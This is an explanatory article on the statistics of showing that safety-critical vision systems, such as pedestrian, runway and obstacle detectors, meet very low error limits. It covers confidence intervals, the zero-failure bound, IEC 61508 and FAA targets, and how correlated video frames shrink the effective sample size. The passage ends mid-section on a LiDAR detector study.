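# Confidence intervals and error estimates for safety-critical computer vision

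## What does it take to show that a vision system meets a very low error limit?

Computer vision programs interpret images. They may name what a photograph contains, mark where the objects in it are, or measure something, such as the distance to a runway. Nearly all current systems use neural networks, which are programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a network by feeding it a large collection of labelled images and gradually changing the numbers until its answers agree with the labels. Nobody writes rules for recognising a pedestrian that could be read and checked, so developers find out how good the network is by counting its errors on a test set, a collection of labelled images that they kept out of the training.

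An ordinary test is good enough for software that sorts holiday photographs, but other uses tolerate very few errors. Cars use cameras to find pedestrians, and developers are building systems that find the runway for a landing aircraft or an obstacle in front of a train. Clinics use vision software to look for early disease in photographs of the retina. For these uses, engineers and regulators set a *limit*, the highest error rate they will accept. Some limits are so low that engineers cannot use an ordinary test to distinguish a system that meets the limit from one with an error rate a thousand times the limit.

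### Error rates, estimates and intervals

The *error rate* of a system is the probability that it is wrong on an input drawn from the conditions it will meet in use. A trained network normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so this probability depends on which images turn up and how often. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about software in general, noting that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. A pedestrian detector has different error rates in Phoenix at noon and in Tromsø in January. A system's *operating conditions* are the inputs it will meet and the frequency of each, and an error rate means little unless they are specified.

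The error limit also requires a definition of what counts as an error. An obstacle detector can fail to report an object that is there (a *missed detection*) or report one that is not (a *false alarm*). These errors have different consequences, so they should usually have separate limits. A single accuracy figure does not show how often each one occurs.

Nobody can compute a vision system's error rate directly, because that would mean testing it on every image it might receive. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, cite 10⁴⁰⁰ as a very conservative lower bound on the number of different 1,200-by-1,200-pixel images a camera could capture. Testers therefore use a sample. If a system gets 2 of 1,000 images wrong, the *test-set estimate* of its error rate is 0.2 percent. The true rate could easily be different. A system with a true error rate of 0.5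 percent would, by chance, make two or fewer errors in about one such test in eight.

A *confidence interval* shows how much uncertainty chance adds to an error estimate. It is a range computed from the data by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95 percent. For 2 errors in 1,000 images, the exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.02 percent to about 0.72 percent, so the upper limit is about three and a half times the estimated error rate of 0.2 percent.

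In safety work the bottom end is of little interest, since no one minds if the system turns out better than expected. Testers can therefore spend the whole 5 percent allowance on the top and compute a one-sided interval, which runs from zero to an *upper bound*. The calculation asks how high the true error rate, p, could be before a result this good became a rare stroke of luck. The probability of two errors or fewer in 1,000 independent images is

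(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1,000 p (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹ + 499,500 p² (1 − p)⁹⁹⁸,

where the terms stand for no errors, one error and two errors. The sum falls as p rises, and it reaches 5 percent when p is about 0.63 percent. That is the upper bound. If the true error rate were any higher, a test would produce two errors or fewer less than one time in twenty.

The 95 percent, which people often misread, describes the method used to compute the interval. If a hundred teams each tested the system on their own 1,000 images, drawn at random from the operating conditions, and computed an interval in this way, then on average at least 95 of the intervals would contain the true error rate. No team would know whether its own interval was one of them. This doesn't mean that the system's error rate has a 95 percent probability of lying in the interval a team computed. That claim would require a *prior*, a probability distribution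 that describes what the team believed about the error rate before the test, and this calculation doesn't use one. Nor does it mean that the system is right on 95 percent of images. The 95 percent also accounts only for chance in which images were drawn. If the labels are wrong, or the test images show dry roads and the car will drive in snow, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true error rate.

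Computer vision also uses the word "confidence" for a second number, which has almost nothing to do with the first. When a network classifies an image, it produces a raw number for each possible answer. A standard formula, the softmax, raises e to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the total of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Raw numbers of 6 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 0 for "background" become roughly 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002. The largest, 0.98, is the network's *confidence score* for that image.

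A network computes a confidence score for each image without access to the right answer, whereas testers compute a confidence interval for the whole system using test images whose right answers they know. The network can give a score of 0.98 to a wrong answer, and it can do so for a whole class of images unlike any in its training. Developers sometimes adjust the scores so that about 98 percent of answers with a score of 0.98 are right. To check whether the adjustment worked, they need labelled images and a confidence interval for the error rate. Checking that answers with a score of 0.999999 are wrong only once in a million takes millions of images, so relying on scores doesn't remove the need for large tests.

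### Being good enough and showing it

A developer might claim that a vision system is accurate, that it meets the error limit, or that somebody has shown that it meets the limit, and these claims are easy to confuse. Accuracy is a score on some set of images, and how high it needs to be depends on the use. An accuracy of 99.8 percent would be excellent in a photo search but terrible in a car. A system meets the limit if its true error rate is at or below it, even if nobody knows that rate. Testers have shown that the system meets the limit only when the upper bound of the confidence interval for its error rate is at or below the limit.

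In the example of 2 errors in 1,000 images, the estimated error rate is 0.2 percent, and the upper bound is 0.63 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the limit is 1 percent, the upper bound is below it, so the test shows at that confidence level that the system meets the limit. If the limit is 0.5 percent, the estimate is below it but the upper bound is above it, so the data are consistent both with a system that meets the limit and with one that doesn't. If the limit is 0.1 percent, the estimate is twice the limit, but the testers still can't conclude that the system fails, because the two-sided interval extends down to 0.02 percent.

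So the width of the interval matters as much as the estimate. Had the testers found 20 errors in 10,000 images, the estimate would still be 0.2 percent, but the upper bound would drop to about 0.29 percent, low enough to show that the system meets a limit of 0.5 percent. The system would be the same, but the testers would know its error rate more precisely. Goldman and Tsotsos note that papers on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) do not routinely report confidence intervals.

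Littlewood and Strigini make a similar distinction for all critical software. They separate three problems: choosing a requirement, building a system that meets it, and gaining confidence that the system meets it. In their view, the third is more often beyond the state of the art. They also insist that a requirement can be meaningful even if nobody can verify it, because it may be exactly what the larger system needs. Their examples from the early 1990s include a processor for urban trains whose probability of failure had to be less than 10⁻¹² per hour.

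### The limits in the standards

The most general limits come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical and electronic equipment. The standard that engineers know as IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), covers equipment that performs a *safety function*, such as shutting down a press when a hand comes too close. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a band of tolerable failure rates. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), a guide from a certification company, reproduces the bands:

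| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The per-demand column is for functions that have to act no more than once a year. Intertek's example is a household smoke alarm, which monitors the air constantly but may never be exposed to a fire. The per-hour column is for functions that have to act more often, or that keep the equipment safe continuously. Each per-hour figure is 10,000 times smaller than the per-demand figure beside it. A year has just under 9,000 hours, so the two columns describe roughly the same danger when a demand comes once a year.

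The error limit for a vision system depends heavily on which column applies. For a camera that watches the track ahead of a train, missed detections are counted per demand if obstacles appear less than once a year, and level 4 means the system must miss fewer than one obstacle in 10,000. False alarms can occur at any time during a journey, so if sudden braking is itself dangerous, it makes more sense to count them per hour. Level 4 then requires fewer than one false alarm in 100 million hours.

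Engineers derive the level for a particular use from a risk analysis or take it from a standard for their industry, because IEC 61508 does not assign one. For road vehicles, Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour, which is the upper edge of level 4. IEC does not allow anyone to claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety system, because it judged in 2010 that relatively complex systems could not do better. Human operators fail far more often than this. HSE, the British regulator of workplace safety, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best.

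These limits apply to a whole safety function. HSE counts every element the function needs, including the power supply, as part of the safety system. In an emergency braking function, the camera, network, computer and brakes therefore share a single limit. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, take the stricter view that each component must meet the requirement in isolation, but the wording of IEC 61508 ties the target to the function. The vision component's own limit therefore has to come from an analysis of the whole function. It could be tighter than the function's limit, because failures in other parts also count towards that limit, or looser, because other parts catch some of the vision component's errors.

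IEC 61508 also distinguishes random failures, as when a part wears out, from systematic ones, which come from faults in the design. It states that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, and it lets developers treat the target as achieved if they have met all the other requirements of the standard. When a network misreads an image, the error is usually systematic, because it comes from the network's training and not from a broken part. Developers can therefore claim level 4 by following good engineering practice, without anyone having measured an upper bound of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

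Aviation has the best-known limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises manufacturers that a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The limit for conditions classed as hazardous is about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

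The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from aircraft certification. In the 1960s, British authorities preparing to certify Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that roughly a tenth of them were caused by the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. To avoid having to add up every hazard, they later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

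The FAA's 10⁻⁹ limit applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, not to each key component as Goldman and Tsotsos state. For a landing system, the condition might be "the aircraft follows a false runway position to the ground and the crew does not notice", and an error by the vision component would be one of several contributors. The FAA adds that meeting the number is not sufficient, and that no single failure, however improbable, may lead to a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that flight-control requirements might make more sense per flight than per hour, since the danger is concentrated at take-off and landing. They also calculate that at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of even one such failure over a 30-year lifetime. They consider this a reasonable requirement for one of many critical systems on board.

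Medical screening sets error limits on a different scale. IEC 61508 excludes medical equipment that complies with a separate series of standards, IEC 60601, and screening programmes usually state their targets per patient. In the 1990s the British Diabetic Association recommended that a screening test for sight-threatening diabetic eye disease should find at least 80 percent of the people who have it and clear at least 95 percent of those who don't. These targets limit missed detections to 20 percent and false alarms to 5 percent, and they apply to the whole screening test, from the photograph to the result.

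Targets this loose can still be sensible, since human readers miss cases too and a screening programme can invite people back at regular intervals. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk where the human activity is prone to failure. A test can also show whether a program meets such a target. If a program misses 26 of 200 patients who have the disease, the estimate is 13 percent and the upper bound is just under 18 percent, below the limit.

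### From hours to images

A limit per hour and a test set of images use different units, and the simplest way to connect them is to count images. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour. If any single error is dangerous, the hourly limit is divided by 108,000 to get the limit per image, so 10⁻⁸ per hour becomes about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. That is one error in about eleven trillion images, or in more than 11,000 years of uninterrupted video.

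This is the strictest possible reading, and no real system needs to meet it. A car at 100 kilometres an hour moves a little less than a metre between images, so a pedestrian whom the network misses once will normally appear in another image before any harm is done. Tracking objects from image to image, or adding a second sensor, relaxes the limit further. If only one error in a thousand led to danger, the limit per image would rise to 9 × 10⁻¹¹. These effects can relax the limit a great deal, but engineers also need evidence of how much.

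Published benchmark scores are far from either figure. Programs tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs from the web, must name the main object in each picture. The usual lenient score counts an answer as correct if the right name is among the program's five best guesses. Goldman and Tsotsos put the best systems at about 99 percent on this score in 2024, an error rate of about 1 percent. At 30 images a second, that would mean more than a thousand errors an hour. The error rate is about a hundred billion times the harshest limit per image, and even a hundredth of it would be about a billion times that limit. Naming objects in web photographs is a different task from driving, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

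Error rates per image can be misleading because real limits are set per hour. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images, which is ten times too often if the car's limit is one failure in 10⁹ images. At 30 images a second, this classifier would make an error about every 926 hours. If every error were dangerous, its failure rate would be about a hundred times what the loosest of the four IEC levels allows.

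A lower error limit requires a narrower confidence interval. As an example of good reporting, Goldman and Tsotsos give an accuracy of 93.5 percent, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points. That would be precise for most benchmarks, but 0.2 percentage points is about twenty billion times the strictest limit per image, so an interval that wide could not show that a system meets the limit, whatever the estimate. Even a test with no errors has this problem, because its upper bound is still above zero. Meyers and colleagues conclude that the usual practice of setting aside part of the data for testing becomes impractical at the precision that safety rules require, especially because every change to the software requires a new evaluation. Goldman and Tsotsos go further and argue that no held-out test set, however large, can show that a system meets such limits, because its images are not a random sample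 of what the system will encounter.

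## How many test images does a very low limit require?

The counts below set aside Goldman and Tsotsos's objection and assume that testers can draw images at random from the operating conditions, that results on different images are independent, and that every label is correct. Real test sets seldom meet these assumptions, so the counts are roughly the minimum for testers who rely on random sampling alone. Even these minimums are very large, and testers can calculate them before collecting any images.

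### A test without errors

The best result a test can give is no errors at all. Let L be the limit and n the number of test images. A system with a true error rate of p gets one random image right with probability 1 − p and, since the images are independent, gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system whose rate is a hair above the limit therefore has a chance of about (1 − L)ⁿ of finishing the test without an error, and a worse system has a smaller chance. Testers who accept a risk of at most δ of passing a system that misses the limit need

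(1 − L)ⁿ ≤ δ.

They can solve this for n by taking logarithms. The logarithm of 1 − L is negative, so dividing by it turns the inequality round:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − L).

This is the *zero-failure bound*. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05, and for a limit of 1 percent the formula gives 2.996 / 0.01005, or 298.07, so the testers need 299 images. With 298, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent would pass slightly more than 5 percent of the time.

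When L is small, ln(1 − L) is almost exactly −L, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so n is about 3/L. Likewise, after n images without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. After 60 operations without a death, a surgeon can be 95 percent confident that the death rate is no higher than about 5 percent.

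The arithmetic is the same whatever counts as an error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at 299 trials for harmful answers from language models at a rate of 1 percent, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives 2,995 for misread entries in financial documents at 0.1 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the numbers of images for a range of limits are:

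| Limit | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | about 300 million | about 470 million | about 630 million |

A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many images. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer. Confidence of 99 percent takes about 4.6/L images and 99.9 percent about 6.9/L, so cutting the risk of passing a bad system from 5 percent to 0.1 percent takes little more than twice the images. A limit of 10⁻⁹ requires about three billion error-free trials, the figure that *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives for software in general. The strictest limit per image for a car, about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, would take some 32 trillion images. ImageNet's validation set, on which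 researchers usually report their scores, has 50,000. A system that classified them all correctly would have shown an error rate below about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

No other way of counting errors on the same images avoids the zero-failure bound. Any test that a system can pass must pass a system that makes no errors, and a system at the limit makes no errors with probability (1 − L)ⁿ. If that probability is more than 5 percent, the test passes bad systems too often, whatever its other rules. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, use the bound as the minimum amount of data to record in each set of driving conditions for a car's laser-based object detector. The detector may still fail the test with that much data, because it may make errors.

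The count includes only images on which the error could occur. If the limit is for missed pedestrians, all three million images needed for a limit of 10⁻⁶ must contain a pedestrian. If one recorded image in fifty contains a pedestrian, the testers have to record 150 million images.

Testing separate limits requires even more images. Testers who want 95 percent confidence that two limits both hold, such as one on missed detections and one on false alarms, can split the 5 percent risk of error equally between them. This raises the requirement for each limit from 3.0/L to 3.7/L. Wiesbrock (2026) gives an example where separate limits matter in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a report on testing obstacle detection for automatic trains. The system may miss at most one person in 10⁸. It misses people with light skin at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and people with dark skin at a rate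 of 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly 10⁻⁸, yet people with dark skin face twice the permitted risk. To show that the limit holds for both groups, testers would need about 370 million error-free images of each.

### What each error costs

A system can make errors and still pass, provided that the test is larger. The exact method of Clopper and Pearson, which gave the upper bound for 2 errors in 1,000 images, works for any number of errors. With k errors in n images, the bound is the value of u that solves

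Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n images go wrong. With k = 0 only one term remains, and u = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the zero-failure bound solved for the error rate.

At low error rates the sum depends almost entirely on the product n × u. For 95 percent confidence, that product has to be 3.00 with no errors, 4.74 with one, 6.30 with two and 7.75 with three. So the test needs about 4.7/L images if the system makes one error, 58 percent more than if it makes none, and about 6.3/L if it makes two. *CORE-RL* (2026) evaluates control programs that learn by trial and error. For a much looser requirement, a 5 percent limit at 90 percent confidence, it lists 45 runs with no failure, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

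Each further error adds slightly fewer images to the required test size than the one before, but always more than 1/L. Ten errors require 17/L images and a hundred require about 118/L. A larger test also allows the estimated error rate to be closer to the limit. It can be at most 59 percent of the limit with ten errors and 85 percent with a hundred.

Extending a test after seeing an error raises the risk of passing a system whose error rate is at the limit L. Suppose testers plan for no errors in 3.0/L images, see one, and continue to 4.7/L images, declaring success if no second error appears. A system at the limit has a 5 percent chance of making no error in the first 3.0/L images, and a further 2.6 percent chance of making exactly one there and none in the extra 1.7/L. Its total chance of passing is therefore 7.6 percent, not the 5 percent the testers stated, and it grows if they allow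 themselves more extensions. They can avoid this by fixing the number of images and the permitted number of errors in advance, or by using a bound that stays valid however often they look at the results. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses such a bound and estimates that it requires a small multiple of the images needed for the fixed-size test.

### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

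Many introductory courses teach a simpler interval, which uses the bell-shaped normal distribution. If p̂ is the share of errors in the test, the 95 percent interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

When there are no errors, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero. By this calculation, ten images without an error would be enough to show that a system never makes errors. With one error in 1,000 images, the lower end of the interval is a negative error rate.

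The formula fails because it calculates the interval's width from the estimated error rate, so a test that happens to find few errors gives both a low estimate and a narrow interval. If the true error rate is 0.3 percent and testers draw 1,000 images, they will see no errors or one error about 20 percent of the time. In those cases, the one-sided version of the formula, which has 1.645 in place of 1.96, gives an upper bound below the true rate. The bound is therefore too low about 20 percent of the time, instead of the nominal 5 percent.

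The same weakness affects planning. Wiesbrock uses a close variant of the interval to calculate how many test cases are needed for a chosen half-width d, and obtains n ≥ (1.96/d)² p̂ for 95 percent confidence. The formula works well for a test that records dozens of errors, but when p̂ is zero, it requires no test cases.

The *Wilson interval* is a better approximation. It contains every true error rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p, with the standard deviation calculated from p itself and not from the estimate. Solving for p gives

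[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a two-sided interval and 1.645 for a one-sided bound. The terms in z² keep the interval open when p̂ is zero. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017), in *How to Learn a Model Checker*, chose this type of interval for neural networks that predict whether a machine such as a quadcopter will reach an unsafe state. Their networks were right between 99.82 and 100 percent of the time, a range in which the normal interval is unreliable.

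For a test of 1,000 images, the one-sided 95 percent upper bounds compare as follows:

| Errors | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.27% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.26% | 0.45% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.43% | 0.60% | 0.63% |

The Wilson bound is slightly lower than the exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound. Testers using it would stop a zero-failure test at 2.7/L images, and a system at the limit would pass 6.7 percent of the time. The extra risk hardly matters for most purposes, but there is little reason to accept it for a safety claim, since any statistics package can compute the Clopper–Pearson bound, which keeps the risk within the stated level when its assumptions hold.

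### The chance that a good system passes

The calculations so far limit the risk of accepting a bad system, but a good system can still easily fail the test. In a zero-failure test with 3/L images, a system with half the permitted error rate makes 1.5 errors on average and passes only about 22 percent of the time. A system with a tenth of the permitted rate passes about 74 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, a system needs an error rate about 13 times lower than the limit, and for a 95 percent chance it needs one 58 times lower. Failing a zero-failure test is therefore weak evidence that a system exceeds the limit.

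Developers can improve a good system's chance of passing by using a larger test that allows some errors. Suppose they want the system with half the permitted error rate to have an 80 percent chance of passing, while a system at the limit still has no more than a 5 percent chance. With 18.2/L images, the test can allow 11 errors, but the good system passes only 79 percent of the time. With 19.4/L images, the test can allow 12 errors, and the good system passes 82 percent of the time. The developers therefore need between six and seven times as many images as in the zero-failure test. For a limit of 10⁻⁶, that is more than 19 million images.

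Published calculations agree closely. Wiesbrock gives a formula, based on the normal approximation, that comes to about 20/L at the same two risks for a system with half the permitted failure rate. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses exact probabilities and finds that 179 examples, or 17.9/L, are enough when the limit is 10 percent and the true rate is 5 percent. This multiplier is lower because errors at rates as high as 10 percent vary slightly less from test to test than the rare-error approximation assumes.

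The number of test images required rises steeply as the true rate approaches the limit. If the true rate is nine-tenths of a very low limit L, a system needs roughly 600/L images to have an 80 percent chance of passing. Priye and colleagues consider a 10 percent limit that must hold in each of fifty groups at once. Each group needs 450 examples when the true rate is 5 percent and 13,407 when it is 9 percent. It may well be cheaper to build a better system than to collect enough data to show that a marginal one is just good enough.

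Haralick (1989), in *Performance Assessment of Near-Perfect Machines*, studied this trade-off for machines that read documents or inspect parts for flaws. A buyer wants few bad machines among those that pass, and a seller wants few good machines to fail. Haralick began with the obvious rule of accepting a machine if its observed error rate is no higher than the limit. If the limit is one error in 10,000 and the test has 10,000 items, a machine can make at most one error and be accepted, but the probability that an accepted machine meets the limit is only 0.45. With 100,000 items and at most ten errors, the probability is 0.83.

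These are probabilities about the machine, so they need a prior. Haralick assumed that every error rate between zero and some maximum was equally likely before the test. Under that assumption, the buyer's and the seller's risks are equal when the machine is allowed at most nL − 1 errors. With 10/L items, the limit is nine errors and each risk is 12.5 percent. With 20/L items, each risk is about 9 percent. Haralick recommends at least 15/L items, which brings each risk to about 10 percent.

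Haralick considered the probability that an accepted machine meets the limit more useful than the guarantee behind a confidence interval. That probability is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but it depends on a prior that the buyer has to justify. His balanced test is also lenient by the standard of a 95 percent upper bound, since a machine exactly at the limit passes the version with 10/L items 46 percent of the time. When a factory buys a machine to check parts, it is reasonable to treat accepting a bad machine and rejecting a good one as equally serious errors. This is harder to defend for a pedestrian detector, because the deaths that a bad system could cause matter more than the money lost by rejecting a good one.

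Haralick's tables also cover stricter acceptance rules. For a test with 3/L items and no permitted errors, they give a 4.8 percent risk that an accepted machine exceeds the error limit L, but 68 percent of the machines that meet the limit fail the test.

Measuring the error rate, for instance to compare two versions of a system, takes far more data than showing that it is below a limit. For a 95 percent interval that extends 10 percent of the true rate p on either side, Wiesbrock's formula with d = p/10 gives n = 384/p, which is enough images for the system to make about 384 errors. If the true rate is 10⁻⁶, the test needs 384 million images. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ takes three million images if the system makes no errors on them.

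### From images to years

The zero-failure bound also applies to limits per hour. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when T is about 3/λ. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour therefore requires about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one camera running day and night. The larger test, which gives a system with half the permitted rate an 80 percent chance of passing, would take one camera more than 220,000 years.

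Counting images instead of hours doesn't shorten the test. At 108,000 images an hour, the limit per image is 108,000 times lower than the limit per hour, so the testers need 108,000 times as many images as hours, which take the same time to record. Even this assumes that each image is an independent sample, and consecutive video images are not.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this conversion for flight-control software at NASA's Langley Research Center. Their example program processes ten inputs a second and is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, so its limit per input is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. A program that only just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure, or 114 years if 10,000 copies ran side by side. To show at 95 percent confidence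 that the program met the requirement, testers would need to run it for three times the average time without a failure.

Faster computers shorten testing only when they can test inputs faster than the inputs arrive in service. Butler and Finelli calculate the effect of testing each input in a tenth of a second. A program that receives one input a day could then be tested to the same requirement in 1.3 years, because a ten-hour flight would contain less than one input. A flight-control program receives ten inputs or more every second, and its designers can't change that. A vision system has the same problem, and although a computer can replay recorded images quickly, someone has to record them first.

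Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this can take longer than running the program. If a person needs ten seconds to check an image, checking three million images takes over 8,000 hours, or between four and five years of full-time work, and checking 300 million takes more than 400 years.

Limits that apply per demand are much easier to test. At the strictest level of IEC 61508, an obstacle detector may miss no more than one obstacle in 10,000. To show that it meets this limit, testers need about 30,000 encounters with obstacles and no misses. A team that staged 100 encounters a day would finish in ten months, though the result would be valid only if the staged obstacles were a fair sample of real ones.

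### What a fleet changes

Many cameras can share the test hours. A thousand cars driving around the clock would collect 3 × 10⁸ hours in 34 years, and a million cars driving an hour a day would do it in 300 days. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford to run more than ten copies of a system, which was realistic for the flight computers they had in mind. A large carmaker now has far more copies on the road, so having too few copies no longer puts a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour out of reach. Aviation has gained less, since 1,000 airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to show 10⁻⁹ per hour.

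Fleet evidence also has drawbacks. Hours from different cars can be added together only if every car runs the same version of the software, and an update after six months restarts the count unless the developer can argue that the old hours still apply. The cars also have to report failures reliably, including cases where the system missed a pedestrian who happened to step aside. Much of the evidence arrives only after the system is in use. A system exactly at the limit would have three dangerous failures on average over 3 × 10⁸ hours, so if it controls the cars, the test puts the people around them at risk.

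Another way to save time would be to extrapolate from a system's improvement during development. Engineers find a fault, remove it, measure how much the failure rate has dropped, and fit a curve called a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. The extrapolated curve predicted that the program would meet the flight-control requirement once engineers had removed 23 faults. But finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of running time, because it would cause failures so rarely. For the other five programs, the figure was between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape across many powers of ten in failure rate for which nobody has data.

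Butler and Finelli found that redundant programs didn't solve the problem either. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, independently of one another, two or more fail together on about three inputs in 10¹². That rate is so low almost entirely because the failures are assumed to be independent, and confirming by testing that joint failures are that rare takes as long as testing a single program to the same limit.

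They concluded that engineers had either to relax their requirements to a level that tests could reach or to give up establishing them by experiment, and they found neither option appealing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest level, but another part of the standard acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. The calculations confirm that difficulty for limits around 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹ per hour, unless the system has an enormous fleet. For a limit of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ per image, patient or obstacle, a few thousand or tens of thousands of independent, representative and correctly labelled cases would be enough.

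## How much is a test image worth if it is similar to others, reused or wrongly labelled?

A test image provides less evidence than the calculations above assume if it resembles others in the test, if testers have used it before or if its label is wrong. Three million such images can provide no more evidence than ten thousand without these problems.

### Images from the same recording

A car that films a pedestrian for ten seconds collects 300 images of one person in one coat against one background. A detector that misses the person in one image will probably miss them in the next, so the 300 images are worth less than 300 separate encounters. Statisticians express the loss as an *effective sample size*, the number of independent images that would measure the error rate equally well. Suppose a test has n images in clips of m images each, and the errors on two images from the same clip have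 correlation r. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated, and 1 if a clip is always entirely right or entirely wrong. The effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) r).

The formula comes from comparing variances. With n independent images and a true error rate of p, the variance of the test-set estimate is p(1 − p)/n. In a clip of m images, the error on each image is correlated with the errors on the m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. Testers then need 1 + (m − 1)r times as many images to get the same precision.

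When errors are rare, r is almost exactly the probability that the detector is wrong on a second image from a clip if it is wrong on the first. The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is then the average number of wrong images in the clip that a randomly chosen wrong image comes from. If a detector always fails in runs of 30 images, the test is only as informative as one with a thirtieth as many independent images.

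For three million images in 10,000 clips of 300, all of them without an error, the figures are:

| Correlation r | Effective sample size | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | about 752,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | about 97,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | about 20,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Even a correlation of r = 0.01 between images from the same clip reduces the effective sample size by three quarters. Taking more images from each clip barely helps, because at r = 0.1, 10,000 clips can never be worth more than 100,000 independent images.

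Testers seldom know r, and they can't estimate it from a test without errors. They could take a value from an earlier version that did make errors, or use a Bayesian prior, but either way they have to defend the choice. The cautious alternative is to treat the whole clip as the *independent unit*, the data that counts as one draw. If the system gets a share L of all images wrong, at least a share L of the clips must contain an error, since the share of wrong images within a clip can't exceed 100%. The probability that a system at the limit gets through 10,000 independent clips without an error is therefore at most (1 − L)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, however its errors are spread. This is the last row of the table.

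### Counting frames and counting recordings

Patel and Jung measured how much this choice matters for driving data. Their detector finds cars in LiDAR frames, the clouds of points that a laser scanner records. Successive frames resemble each other, as video images do. Patel and Jung trained four networks of the same design from different random starting points, and kept a detection only if at least three networks drew a box there. They then computed two measures of uncertainty, one that rises when the networks disagree about the box's position and size, and one that rises when they become less confident that a car is present. The system rejects detections above an uncertainty threshold and passes the rest to the software that plans the car's path.

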